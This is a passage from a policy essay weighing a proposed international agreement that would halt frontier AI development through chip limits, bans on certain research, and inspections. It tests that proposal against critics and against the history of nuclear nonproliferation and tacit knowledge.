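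The 16-chip limit would have to shrink as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cautiously assume that the compute needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a single H100 could do the work of the original sixteen after two and a half years. At Scher's own median rate of 16-fold for followers, it would take one year. Inspectors would then have to watch individual graphics cards, which might be impossible and which the drafters say would be wrong in any case. A sudden advance, which would give little warning, would be worse, as would a new approach to AI that needed few chips from the start.

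They would therefore restrict four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, better ways of making AI chips, and better chip designs. An international body would decide which projects to forbid and which to allow under supervision. States could not fund, teach or publish forbidden work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal.

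#### Freedom to do science

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so limiting only one would still allow dangerous progress through the other. They hope to keep the banned area narrow, which may be hard. Google's researchers designed the Transformer for translating languages, which looked like a specific use, but it became the basis of general-purpose AI. A referee in 2017 could hardly have known whether it belonged in the banned area.

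The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an American legal precedent. It makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The courts have never settled whether this violates the constitutional protection of free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from describing the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

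Both sides cite the American rules that treated encryption software as a weapon until 1996, the drafters as an example of existing legal machinery and Kapoor and Narayanan as a warning. The government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing encryption software, and courts and officials later rolled the restrictions back. Encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. Kapoor and Narayanan worry more that each new technology would bring another round of controls, and that supporters never say where they would stop. The drafters let the international body redefine forbidden research as circumstances change, which does little to address that worry.

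They answer the charge of authoritarianism by comparing their plan with the present course, under which, they argue, a private company will probably build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people will control it. That is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but a much weaker one for someone who worries only about hackers and doubts that the rest will happen.

#### Enforcement

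Inspecting chips would not reveal most research, since a single server was enough to develop many of the methods Barnett catalogued, including the Transformer. Officials would have to watch people instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. States would interview researchers, follow where they worked, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Any member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site. The host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

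The drafters admit that a few people working on ordinary computers could go undetected. Barnett adds that researchers could move to states that refuse inspection, and that governments might not open their own classified programmes to rivals. Controls on human researchers would also matter far less if AI systems did the research.

A leaky ban could still slow progress a good deal. Most researchers want a legal job, and a method that its inventor can't publish spreads slowly. The ban on large runs would also help, because the value of some of the best methods becomes clear only at large scale. But followers could still learn from the existing literature after new work stopped, so the compute they needed would keep falling for a while.

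Scher and colleagues say that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement, and they propose building towards it in stages. Kapoor and Narayanan think that relying on restriction is itself risky, since a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat it and leave society without other defences.

### The nuclear comparison

Both sides borrow arguments from nuclear weapons, where knowledge spread but a physical barrier held fairly well. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory set out to learn whether competent outsiders could design a bomb using only unclassified information. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), it hired three physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew little about the subject. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) reports that after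 three person-years they had a credible design for a plutonium bomb about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a bomb on paper. The 2012 blog post *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* points out that this is trivial compared with producing the plutonium, casting the explosives and safely assembling the device. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, puts enriched uranium or plutonium first in his list of what a state needs. Optimists make a similar argument about AI, that having the algorithms is trivial compared with getting the chips.

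The design may also have been harder to use than it looked. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people can't fully write down. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, that skill would die with them, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of it. In that limited sense, nuclear weapons could be "uninvented". In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi gave the example of the wartime atomic project, whose physicists expected the difficulty to lie in making plutonium and enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts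 the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, so Kapoor and Narayanan go too far when they reject the comparison with nuclear weapons because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. The better objection is that the size of AI's bottleneck keeps changing. The Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and physics sets a minimum not very far below that. If the requirement had fallen threefold every year, which is the cautious estimate for AI, 25 grams would have been enough after five years. Toner imagines the uranium needed for a weapon shrinking until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

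Each bomb also needs its own plutonium, whereas a developer needs training chips only once per model, however many people copy the weights.

Chips are also harder to monitor than uranium, because the same H100 can answer customers' questions and train a forbidden model. The drafters model their monitoring on the inspections that let countries run nuclear power stations. But power stations generally use uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons need around 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, since training needs much faster links than inference does. That might work with today's methods, but researchers are developing ways to train over slow links.

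Practical skill also matters in AI, particularly for keeping thousands of chips working together through a long training run. Some of that skill might fade during a halt of several decades. But much more of AI's know-how exists as code, which other people can run with the same results.
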